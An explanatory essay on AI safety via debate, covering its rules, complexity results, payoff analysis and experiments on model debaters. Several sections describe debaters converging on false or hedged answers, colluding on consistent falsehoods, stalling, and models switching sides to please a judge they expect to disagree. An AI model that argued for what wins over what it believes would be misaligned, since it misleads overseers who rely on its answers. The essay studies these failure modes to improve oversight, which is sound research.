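# Defensible answers and true answers in AI safety via debate

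## The debate game and the claim that honesty wins

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that the people training them cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, each answer a question and then argue for their answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the debater that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do.

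A common way of training AI models is to have a person rate what the system did. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are too hard to demonstrate but easy to recognise when done well. For still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its objection might itself be mistaken, so the first system needs a chance to reply. Debate lets the two systems continue this exchange until the person has enough information to judge the answer.

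An expert can be right and still struggle in such an exchange. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that people at OpenAI held in 2019 over confusing physics puzzles. One puzzle was whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. Elizabeth Barnes argued both sides. She was confident that, friction aside, the water travels equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The tidy argument for the other answer was that, by Bernoulli's principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and higher pressure makes water squirt farther, so water squirts farther from the pipe with the higher pressure. When arguing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step. The perpetual-motion argument might still have convinced a judge, but the team wanted debates to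 depend on one small claim that the judge can check, since that seemed more likely to work in fields the judge does not understand.

Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but much less often able to write down, in reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify at every step. The expert's reasons may rest on concepts that the layperson lacks and that the expert trusts from long experience but cannot derive. If an employer paid a physicist according to how good each answer looked to a layperson, Barnes and colleagues would expect lazy and incorrect answers. A debater's reward also depends on a layperson's verdict, but a debater faces an opponent who can expose a bad answer. A recurring question in the literature on debate is how far the opponent closes the gap between the answer a debater believes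 and the answer it can win with.

### The rules

In the simplest version, the game that Irving and colleagues propose has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Each debater therefore tries to maximise its probability of winning.

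The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for instance that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing. The reward does not depend on an answer key. This makes the method attractive, because nobody has an answer key for the questions that matter, but it also raises the worry that the reward may favour whatever a judge can be persuaded to accept. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most of the debates. The debaters learn by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, in which copies of one model compete and improve together.

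Under these rules, each debater chooses what to argue for, unlike a barrister or a student at a debating contest. Both debaters may give the same answer, and neither has to lie. Many experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, because that makes it easy to measure how often the correct answer wins.

Once trained, the system can stop after step 2 and give the user an opening answer without a debate. The arguments matter because they teach the system what to say first. A debater that has learned which answers survive an argument will open with one of those.

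To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer without an opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy, in which the consultant works out its own answer and defends it. In forced consultancy, the experimenter assigns the answer, sometimes one the consultant would never endorse, which can make consultancy look worse than it is. Compared with open consultancy, adding a critic helped the judge on coding and logic problems in three of five debater-judge pairings and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The models had no training in debate, so the result is evidence about how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, and only indirect evidence about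 what a debater would learn to say.

### Why a lie should lose

The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. The judge would find this answer hard to assess alone, because there may be a better destination nobody has mentioned. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, the debate could end there. Alice would have to open with the best destination, because Bob could beat any other choice by naming a better one.

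Usually the judge is missing some relevant information. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't considered this and now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater gives up because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii, even if it is the best choice, because she chose to defend Alaska and Bali was enough to counter it.

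The judge never hears most of the relevant considerations, such as the beaches, the month, or the weather in Alaska in summer. A debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and replies. That path is evidence about the whole tree only because each debater picked the strongest move it could find at every turn, just as a single game between two strong Go players gives some evidence about the opening move. If Alice's opponent were weak or careless, her answer of Alaska could win and the judge would learn very little.

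Irving and colleagues state their hopes in terms of equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. They hope that, if the central claim holds, both debaters at every equilibrium try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training can get close to such an equilibrium, and that debaters there are about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures. They present the central claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's public announcement, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury and concedes that humans might be poor judges.

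In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) define the role of equilibrium more precisely by splitting the game into an answering phase and an arguing phase. For any two opening answers, best play in the arguing phase gives each debater a definite expected payoff. A skilled debater can work out that payoff in advance and choose its answer accordingly. Kovařík and Carey then judge a debate design by how far from the truth the debaters' answers can be under optimal play. The rules of their game do not require honesty, so debaters answer honestly at equilibrium if and only if the judge and the format make accurate answers the most persuasive ones.

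### What the complexity theory establishes

The formal case for debate replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. If H answers questions alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI supplies a proof and H only checks it, the class grows to NP. In a debate between two AIs, Alice makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and Alice wins if there is an x such that H(question, x, y) = 1 for every y Bob might choose. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge exists under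 which optimal play gives the correct answer. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors, especially at the last step, where the dispute has been reduced to something the judge can check.

Counting primes shows how the shrinking works. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob points to a false one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For numbers up to n binary digits this takes about n rounds, while listing the primes would take on the order of 2ⁿ steps. The judge needs only addition, subtraction and one primality test. However, Bob has to know which half is wrong at every split, and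 a debater with limited computing power might know only that the total is false.

Later results strengthen parts of this argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the transcript, and that the number of bits read grows with the logarithm of the question's length. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for debaters with limited computing power in which honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The protocol applies to problems that can be broken into parts without the answer depending on just a few of them.

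Training might not find the honest strategy even if that strategy wins. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that a winning strategy can exist without any learner being able to discover it. They also find that debate can be very sensitive to bad verdicts, since one bad verdict can cause several wrong answers. They construct problems on which a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes, but with k corrupted verdicts every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d times k.

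### True, believed, defensible and accepted answers

Arguments about debate often conflate four kinds of answer. The true answer is the correct one, whatever anyone believes or can show. The believed answer is the one the debater rates most likely to be correct, and honesty requires giving it. A defensible answer wins at least half the time against every rival answer when both sides argue as well as they can. The accepted answer is the one the judge picks at the end of an actual debate.

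The reward depends only on whether the judge accepts an answer. The hope is that strong opponents will defeat answers that could win only by luck or bluster, so that the accepted answers are defensible. If the central claim holds, defensible answers are also true. A debater that knows its subject will then believe them too, but any of these steps can fail.

A debater who makes an honest mistake believes an answer that is not true. Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years, and anyone who vouched for such a proof in that time was honest but wrong. No training method can entirely prevent these mistakes, and they do not count against a debater's honesty.

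The first debate experiment offers a clear example of an answer that a player believes but cannot defend. Irving and colleagues had two AI players argue over which handwritten digit an image showed. The players saw the whole image. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the players took turns revealing. They could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke. One player argued for the real digit, and the other committed in advance to a wrong one. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, whereas the judge was 59.4% accurate when shown six random pixels, which is evidence that an opponent helps. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an eight or a nine. A five can pass for an eight because the honest player cannot show the judge a blank spot where an eight would have ink. On those images, a player rewarded for winning does better to say "eight",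 even though it can see that the digit is a five.

A false answer can also be defensible. Suppose both debaters saw a coin land heads, the judge did not, and the only answers allowed are "heads" and "tails". Neither debater can give the judge any evidence. If the judge picks at random, each answer wins half the time, so "tails" is as defensible as "heads".

The answer a judge accepts can differ from the defensible answer when a debater plays badly or the debate stops too soon. In the vacation example, a judge who rules right after the passport objection accepts Alaska. One more statement, about expedited passport service, would have answered the objection and made Bali the better choice again.

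Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models a debate in which the true answer is harder to argue for. There are two possible answers, and each piece of evidence for the true one moves the judge slightly less than a piece of evidence for the false one. Two debaters, who both know the truth and care a little that the judge gets it right, answer one after the other. If the first gives the true answer, the second can give the false one and win, provided the debate is long enough to outweigh the judge's initial opinion. So the first debater gives the false answer, and the second does the same, because it would otherwise be certain to lose and now has an even chance of winning. Since the debaters agree, no debate takes place, and the judge has to accept the false answer without hearing any argument against it. With an odd number of debaters, the same model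 yields the true answer.

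## Why the payoff rewards answers a debater can defend

Sornwanee's model has only two possible answers and a fixed gap in how easy they are to support. The same reasoning applies to any number of answers and any judge, given the chance that one answer beats the other in each pair.

### Win probabilities

Let W(a, b) be the chance that the judge picks answer a over answer b when both debaters argue as well as they can. One debater must win, so W(a, b) + W(b, a) = 1. If both debaters give the same answer, each wins half the time, so W(a, a) = 0.5.

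Kovařík and Carey noted that a skilled debater can work out W(a, b) before choosing an answer, because all optimal ways of playing a zero-sum game have the same expected result. If a coin toss decides who speaks first, neither side has a built-in advantage. Choosing an answer is then like choosing a move in rock-paper-scissors, where both players pick at once and the outcome is read from a table.

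A debater that answers a when its opponent answers b wins with probability W(a, b). This payoff doesn't depend on what the debater believes, so two debaters with opposite beliefs, given the same arguments and the same judge, have the same payoffs and the same best answer.

Lechner and colleagues count a debater's lost verdicts and wrong answers separately over a series of questions. Earlier formal work has the debater minimise lost verdicts. If the debaters know exactly how the judge decides, and the judge's rule leads to the true answer under best play, a debater that loses no verdicts also gives no wrong answers. If the rule leads to a wrong answer instead, a debater could win every verdict and be wrong every time.

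Belief still matters indirectly, because a debater that believes an answer usually has reasons it can use as arguments. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) found that models argued more persuasively for what they believed, even though they tended to side with the view they expected the judge to hold.

The right side can win a debate just because it has more arguments to choose from. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, each biased towards one side, submit four historical examples each, and the politician checks them. Of 40 relevant cases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. Both economists can find four, so the examples alone don't show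 which side has more support. But the politician can announce an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names, and the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that fit.

Suppose the politician ranks every possible set of four examples at random and sides with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the economist with 8 can form 70, so the economist with 8 wins about one debate in 500. Neither economist cares about the truth, and the rule favours the true answer because more examples support it. It would favour a false answer just as strongly if the false answer had more examples behind it.

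### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A question has a true answer T, which both debaters believe with 90% confidence. C is the consensus answer, the one the judge finds plausible before hearing any argument. H is a hedge, a weaker version of T that gives an opponent less to attack. Each entry below is the chance that the answer on the left beats the answer at the top.

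| Answer given | Against T | Against C | Against H |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (true, believed at 90%) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| C (consensus) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| H (hedge) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Suppose both debaters start out honest and say T. One of them can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by switching to C. The best reply to C is H, which wins 55% of the time. No answer does better against H than H itself, so both debaters end up saying H and stay there.

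The debaters' 90% confidence in T isn't used to calculate the payoffs. The table and the outcome would be the same if they were 60% or 99.9% sure, unless the extra confidence came with better arguments.

If the same debaters have a better judge, for whom W(T, C) = 0.70 and W(T, H) = 0.65, then T wins more than half the time against each rival. Both debaters therefore say T, although they know no more than before and care no more about honesty.

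The debaters switch from H to T abruptly, once T's chance of winning against each rival passes 0.5. If the judge improves enough to raise those chances to 0.49, T does far better than it did at first, but both debaters still say H until the chances pass 0.5. Improving the judge on only one comparison may also leave their choice unchanged. With W(T, C) = 0.70 but W(T, H) still at 0.40, H remains the best answer to give. An experimenter who tested T only against C would see the truth win 70% of debates and could wrongly conclude that debate rewards honesty on this question.

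### When honesty is the best strategy

Honesty is optimal for a debater exactly when its believed answer is defensible, meaning that it wins at least half the time against every rival answer. If both debaters give the believed answer T, each wins half the time. A debater that switches to a rival answer b wins with probability 1 − W(T, b), which is more than half only if T wins less than half the time against b. A single rival that beats T more than half the time is therefore enough to make honesty a losing policy.

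The digit experiment described earlier comes close to testing this directly. For each image, Irving and colleagues played the game against all nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of those lies succeeded. The honest player's 88.9% win rate is therefore an estimate of how often the true digit could be defended against every wrong one before that particular judge. Experiments that pair the correct answer with a single wrong one chosen by the experimenter are a less demanding test.

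If T wins more than half the time against every rival, saying T is the only equilibrium. If T only ties with some rival, saying T is one equilibrium among several, and the payoff gives a debater no reason to prefer it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) rule this out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by counting a debate protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions.

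Ties could be common. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* and its comments, Abram Demski and Rohin Shah discuss what happens if every argument, honest or not, has some reply that will convince the judge. The last speaker then wins, so if the speaking order is random, all answers tie. Demski concluded that honesty would be a very weak equilibrium, since a debater would have no reason to prefer or avoid it.

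Demski proposed a different payoff, in which refuting an argument earns one point and having an argument refuted loses two, so that a beaten debater would rather concede than invent another bad reply. Shah objected that a debater could then open with a dishonest argument, and its opponent might concede for fear of being refuted in turn. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem. Shah argued more broadly that if every statement has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the unique equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes an honest argument from a dishonest one.

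The condition also shows that a judge's systematic errors matter more than random ones. If a judge reaches the verdicts behind the table but reverses a random fraction e of them, a win probability of W becomes W + e(1 − 2W). With W = 0.70 and three verdicts in ten reversed, T still wins 58% of the time. As long as e is below half, random errors shrink T's lead without removing it, so the best answer stays the same. A consistent bias towards the consensus answer, however, can push T's win probability below half. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, accordingly says that random errors should average out over training but systematic ones need a bound. That claim is about the outcome of training, whereas Lechner and colleagues' more pessimistic result concerns learners that have not yet worked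 out how the judge decides, and verdicts that an adversary could corrupt at the worst moments.

#### When every answer loses to some other

Sometimes no answer is defensible. Suppose, again as an illustration, that T beats C 60% of the time, C beats H 70% of the time, and H beats T 80% of the time. Whichever answer one debater settles on, the other can choose one that usually beats it, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random in fixed proportions. Here, each debater says T a third of the time, C half the time and H a sixth of the time. C is the most common answer, even though it usually loses to the truth, because it is the only answer that usually beats the hedge.

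Dudík and colleagues (2015) show in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that any table of pairwise preferences has a mixture of this kind, which they call a von Neumann winner, that does at least as well as every rival. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study a game with the same structure, in which two language models compete to produce the preferred response. They prove that the models randomise if and only if no single response has majority support against every other. When the models do randomise and there are no ties, they use at least three responses.

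Liu and colleagues also calculate how likely an unbeaten response is when several raters each rank the responses partly at random. With three raters, the chance falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves it. A judge who has heard good arguments about a factual question should be much less random than these raters. The result is more worrying for open-ended questions, where thousands of answers are possible and the verdict depends largely on taste.

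### Why two debaters can agree on a wrong answer

In the first version of the worked example, both debaters answer H and each wins half the time. A debater that switched to T would win 40% of the time. Both may be confident that T is true, and each may know that the other is confident too, but neither gains by answering T unless T can beat H. In training, a debater will sometimes try T anyway, lose most of those debates, and learn to avoid T.

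The judge sees two debaters in agreement and hears no argument for T. Agreement between two people is reassuring when both were free to object and could gain by objecting. Here an objection would lower the debater's chance of winning by ten percentage points, so the judge learns only that neither debater had an answer that could beat H.

In a passage headed "No one is forced to lie," Irving and colleagues respond to the worry that debate trains systems to deceive. They see two benefits in letting debaters choose what to argue for. Nobody has to define in advance what fooling the judge would mean, and no debater has the explicit task of fooling the judge.

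The reply describes the rules correctly, and the freedom to choose answers is valuable with the better judge. If an experimenter assigned T to one debater and H to the other, that judge would pick T 65% of the time. Debaters that choose for themselves both say T, so the judge always gets the true answer. With the weaker judge, assigned sides would lead to T 40% of the time, but debaters that choose for themselves both say H, so the judge never hears the case for T. Letting debaters choose therefore exaggerates the judge's existing tendency, and the reply succeeds only on questions where the judge would already pick the true answer more often than not.

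A debater might care about honesty for its own sake. In the worked example, it would say T despite H if it valued telling the truth at more than a tenth of a win. The threshold is higher in Sornwanee's model, where the second debater can turn an even chance of winning into a certain win by contradicting a true answer. It would refrain only if it valued the judge's being right at more than half a win. The debate payoff doesn't create this motive, so it would have to come from elsewhere in the debater's training and survive many rounds of being penalised.

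Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply. Debaters rewarded for appearing honest could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but false. The payoff leaves out the debaters' beliefs because the people running the debate cannot observe them.

An answer can also lose even when the judge knows it is correct. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Joe Collman gives an example where the question is what 2 + 2 equals. Alice answers "4". Bob ignores the question, describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues convincingly that rewarding such answers would be best for the world. A judge who cares about consequences may choose Bob regardless of the instructions. In that case, W("4", Bob's plan)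 is below half, and both debaters learn to ignore the question.

One reader objected that the judge could mark "4" as correct and use Bob's plan anyway. Collman had anticipated this, arguing that the judge might still reward Bob to encourage more such answers. Collman thinks that allowing only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers would largely remove the problem in practice but make the system much less useful. The scenario is speculative and assumes debaters far more capable than their judge. But it shows that W has to describe what the judge can be persuaded to do, which may differ from what the judge's instructions require.

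### Feature debates

The worked example took the win probabilities as given. Kovařík and Carey built a simple model, the feature debate, that lets us derive these probabilities from facts about the world and the judge. The model generalises the digit experiment. A world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, like the brightness of a pixel. A question asks for the value of some function f of those features, also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both debaters can see every feature. The debate runs as follows.

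1. Each debater states a number as its answer, a₁ for the first debater and a₂ for the second.
2. The debaters take turns revealing features until each has revealed N of them.
3. The judge starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible world, updates it on the revealed features, and arrives at a final estimate m of the value of f.
4. Debater 1 receives |m − a₂| − |m − a₁|, and debater 2 receives the negative of that. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate comes out ahead.

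The debaters in this model never misreport a feature, because an opponent could expose the lie and the judge, who can check one feature per debate, could penalise it. A debater therefore decides only which true things to say.

Kovařík and Carey grade a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. They measure the error of a debate as the distance between the winning answer and the true value of f. A design is truth-promoting if, in every possible world, every optimal way of playing produces zero error, and ε-truth-promoting if the error is never more than ε. A design in which the truth usually wins can still fail badly under this standard, because even one world where a false answer is optimal counts against it.

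Their basic result is that every answer between two values is optimal and every answer outside them does worse. These values are the judge's final estimates when one debater pushes the estimate up and the other pushes it down. The estimate ends at the lower value if the debater pushing down speaks last, and at the higher value if the other does. The true value of f may lie outside this range, and then no optimal debater gives it.

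#### When the truth wins

If f depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features by itself, and the judge then knows the true value. If f depends on N + 1 features, this is no longer guaranteed. The error can be 1, the maximum, in some worlds, and for some questions it averages one half.

Kovařík and Carey give the example of a claim that is true only if all its parts are true. Let f be 1 if the first K features all equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The judge thinks each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the actual world they are all 1, so the true answer is 1. If K = 10, the judge's estimate starts at 1/1024. The debater arguing for 1 reveals relevant features one at a time, and each doubles the estimate. The opponent uses its turns to reveal irrelevant features.

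| Features each debater may reveal | Judge's final estimate, and so the best answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32 | 31/32 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Both debaters can see all ten features and are certain that the answer is 1, but with five turns each, both answer 1/32. A debater that said 1 would finish 31/32 of a point behind.

In another example, f is 1 if an odd number of the first K features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The judge estimates one half until all K features are revealed. If K is greater than N, either debater can keep the estimate at one half by withholding what it knows. Both debaters then answer "one half", even though they know the true value, which is always 0 or 1. The reason depends on how the payoff scores stated probabilities.

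If the judge's prior in this example is changed so that features equal to 1 seem rare, the judge becomes confident at every stage and wrong about half the time. After each revealed 1, the judge assumes no more will follow and switches to the opposite answer, so the last speaker decides the outcome. Kovařík and Carey base a practical check on this effect. If swapping the speaking order moves the judge's final estimate from 0.3 to 0.7, every answer in between is optimal, and at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the truth. A large effect of speaking order is therefore a sign that a debate design is not tracking the truth, and an experimenter can measure that effect without knowing any correct answers.

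Debaters can also stall. Kovařík and Carey alter a question so that one unlikely feature would make the answer 0 unless a second, equally unlikely feature cancels it. Both features are present in the actual world, so the answer doesn't change. But if the dishonest debater reveals the first, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the second. In a worse version, each objection takes k turns to answer, and a dishonest debater with enough objections can use up the judge's patience before the honest debater gets to the main point.

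#### Two kinds of question that work better

Debate does better when each argument counts separately, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Kovařík and Carey model this case by letting each piece of evidence add a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true. Each debater then presents its N strongest pieces, and speaking order doesn't matter. The single optimal answer is the judge's starting log-odds plus the weight of the N strongest pieces for the claim, minus the weight of the N strongest against it. The error depends on how much evidence each side has not yet presented when the debate ends.

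A short debate therefore favours a side with a few strong points over a side with many weak ones. Suppose the judge starts out undecided, twenty pieces of evidence each add 0.5 to the log-odds of a claim, and three pieces each subtract 2. All the evidence together comes to +4, a probability of about 98%. With three turns each, the total is 1.5 − 6 = −4.5, so both debaters state a probability of about 1%. With twelve turns each they state 50%, and they reach 98% only with twenty.

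The other favourable case is a question where later features matter less and less. If each feature matters at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much f can vary between worlds. The bound is L/16 after 16 rounds and L/1024 after 100, so the debaters get close to the truth long before they have revealed everything. Kovařík and Carey don't attach much importance to these exact weights. The result shows that a known limit on how much each argument can matter also limits the error.

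### What these results assume about the judge

All of these results depend on the judge's ability to check facts. Without it, the debaters' messages would be cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that have no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and that nobody can verify. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares debate between persuaders to a cheap-talk game and points to its "babbling equilibrium", where the messages carry no information because each sender wants to persuade rather than inform. In feature debates every statement is true and the judge knows it, so even a debater that cares only about winning informs the judge.

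The theorem that long enough debates promote truth also assumes that the judge can work out f once all the relevant features are visible. This is easy for a digit, but a judge could hear every fact relevant to a question about economic policy and still combine them wrongly. Li and colleagues' recent protocol, in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, makes a similar assumption. They model human judgement as an oracle, a function that returns a fixed verdict on any claim. The protocol guarantees that the debate's answer will agree with the oracle's verdicts on the smallest claims, whether or not those verdicts are correct.

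Some of the failures depend on a judge who is too naive. Kovařík and Carey's judge treats revealed features as if they were picked at random, even though the debaters chose them. In the ten-feature example, a debater arguing for 0 could win at once by revealing a single relevant feature equal to 0. If the debater never did so, a more careful judge would infer that no such feature existed, and five turns might then be enough. This reasoning does not help with the odd-or-even question, because no single feature would settle it for either side, so the judge can infer nothing from what a debater leaves out.

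The main results also assume that the judge's prior is correct. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying biased judges but leave that to future work. If the revealed features fix the value of f completely, as in the ten-feature example with ten turns, the judge reaches the truth from any prior that did not rule out the actual world. If the evidence only shifts probabilities, the bias stays in the verdict however long the debate lasts. In the illustration with twenty weak arguments and three strong ones, a judge who starts at log-odds of −5 (about 150 to 1 against the claim) when even odds would have been right ends at −1, a probability of about 27%, after hearing all the evidence. Each debater's best answer is then 27%, even though both know that the right figure is 98%.

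## Choosing the answer the judge already expects

In the worked example, a debater that was 90% sure of the true answer T could still gain by switching to the consensus answer C. The size of the gain depends on the judge's initial beliefs and how much argument can change them.

Suppose the judge starts at log-odds of −4 for the true answer, about 55 to 1 against it. In each round, the debater arguing for the truth adds 2 to the log-odds and its opponent subtracts 1. After three rounds the judge still favours the consensus answer, so a debater who wants to win a three-round debate would give that answer. After five rounds the judge favours the true answer. This judge is hard to persuade but fair, so a longer debate solves the problem.

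If the judge also gives unwelcome arguments only a third of the weight they deserve, each round adds about 0.67 for the truth and subtracts 1, so the truth falls further behind the longer the debate lasts. Psychologists call this kind of distortion belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs rather than by its logic.

### Belief bias and its proposed remedies

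The first reason Irving and colleagues give for worrying about debate is that Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind when Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already accepts. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's argument may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They argue, by analogy with their PSPACE theorem, that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve in practice. They don't know whether people are above that threshold.

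"AI safety via debate" raises particular doubts about moral questions, where people may start from a mistaken sentiment and hold on to it. One test it suggests is to pick a subject on which people answering alone tend to be biased, and see whether the bias shrinks as debates go from one step to two or three. It also proposes five remedies in case people turn out to be poor judges.

1. Take a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges.
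2. Give better judges more weight. Psychologists have partly predicted people's belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
3. Change the instructions or the setting. People can score higher on science tests when the instructions ask about knowledge rather than belief. Studies of time pressure disagree about whether it affects belief bias.
4. Find out which questions people judge badly, and don't rely on their verdicts there.
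5. Train the judges, or let them improve with practice.

Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but makes a shared mistake more likely. If each judge has a 60% chance of siding with a false consensus, a majority of three will side with it 65% of the time. Irving and colleagues also expect skilled debaters to try to influence judges' belief bias. This would help true answers win if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt them otherwise.

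### What models choose when they know the judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether models choose a side to suit the judge. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer: 200 moral scenarios from the MoralChoice dataset, 50 moral dilemmas from cognitive science papers, and 50 matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

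The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all four. To measure what each model believed, the researchers asked it every question five times and recorded its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer. This left 145 questions that all four models answered consistently, although the researchers call their measure of belief relatively weak.

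For each question, they wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. When a model ranked duty above retribution, for example, they described the judge as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and win, and asked which side it wanted to defend. In a control prompt, they gave the same goal but did not describe the judge.

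The models frequently abandoned their earlier view when they were given the description, but rarely did so without it. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Both prompts told the models to win, so that instruction alone was not enough to make them give up their views. They did so when they also had a reason to think the judge disagreed.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often in debate than in consultancy. The two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, even though an opponent can attack an answer chosen to please the judge.

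The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the description. It was told to stay objective and decide which debater made the more convincing case. The experiment therefore shows what the models expected to work, but can't show whether switching sides won them more debates. The researchers did no training, but a debater trained on this judge's verdicts would have learned to ignore the description, because it didn't affect the verdicts.

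#### Arguing for what one believes

Judges favoured debaters that argued for their own beliefs. In the simultaneous debates, every model argued both sides of each question. Carro and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess, one for arguing for its belief and one for arguing against it. The first rating was higher for all four models, and consultancy showed the same pattern. If this holds generally, a debater that switches sides becomes less persuasive, so switching helps it only if the judge's initial lean more than makes up for the loss.

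However, the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs. It ruled on each question many times, with different models arguing, and usually chose the same side: 77.7% of the time in consultancy, 84.5% in simultaneous debate and 85.9% in sequential debate. Choosing at random would have produced about 64%, 58% and 61%, because the measure counts whichever side the judge chose more often. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its decisions. They did not measure those beliefs, but many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they lack, have a conventional answer, so a model defending its own view would often have been defending the judge's view too.

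Speaking order could sway the judge. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in all but one pairing of models.

The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. They were also slightly more combative. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying can in people, but they are unsure whether the comparison applies to AI models. The better-rated arguments won less often, as one would expect if the judge was deciding largely on the conclusion.

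In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues give more direct evidence of belief bias in model judges, using a set of 27,756 persuasive arguments they built. Models scored a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs higher than a well-made argument against those beliefs, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. GPT-5-chat's ratings seem to show the opposite pattern, unless it disagreed with the debaters more often than one would expect.

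### When a debater gives the answer it would give anyway

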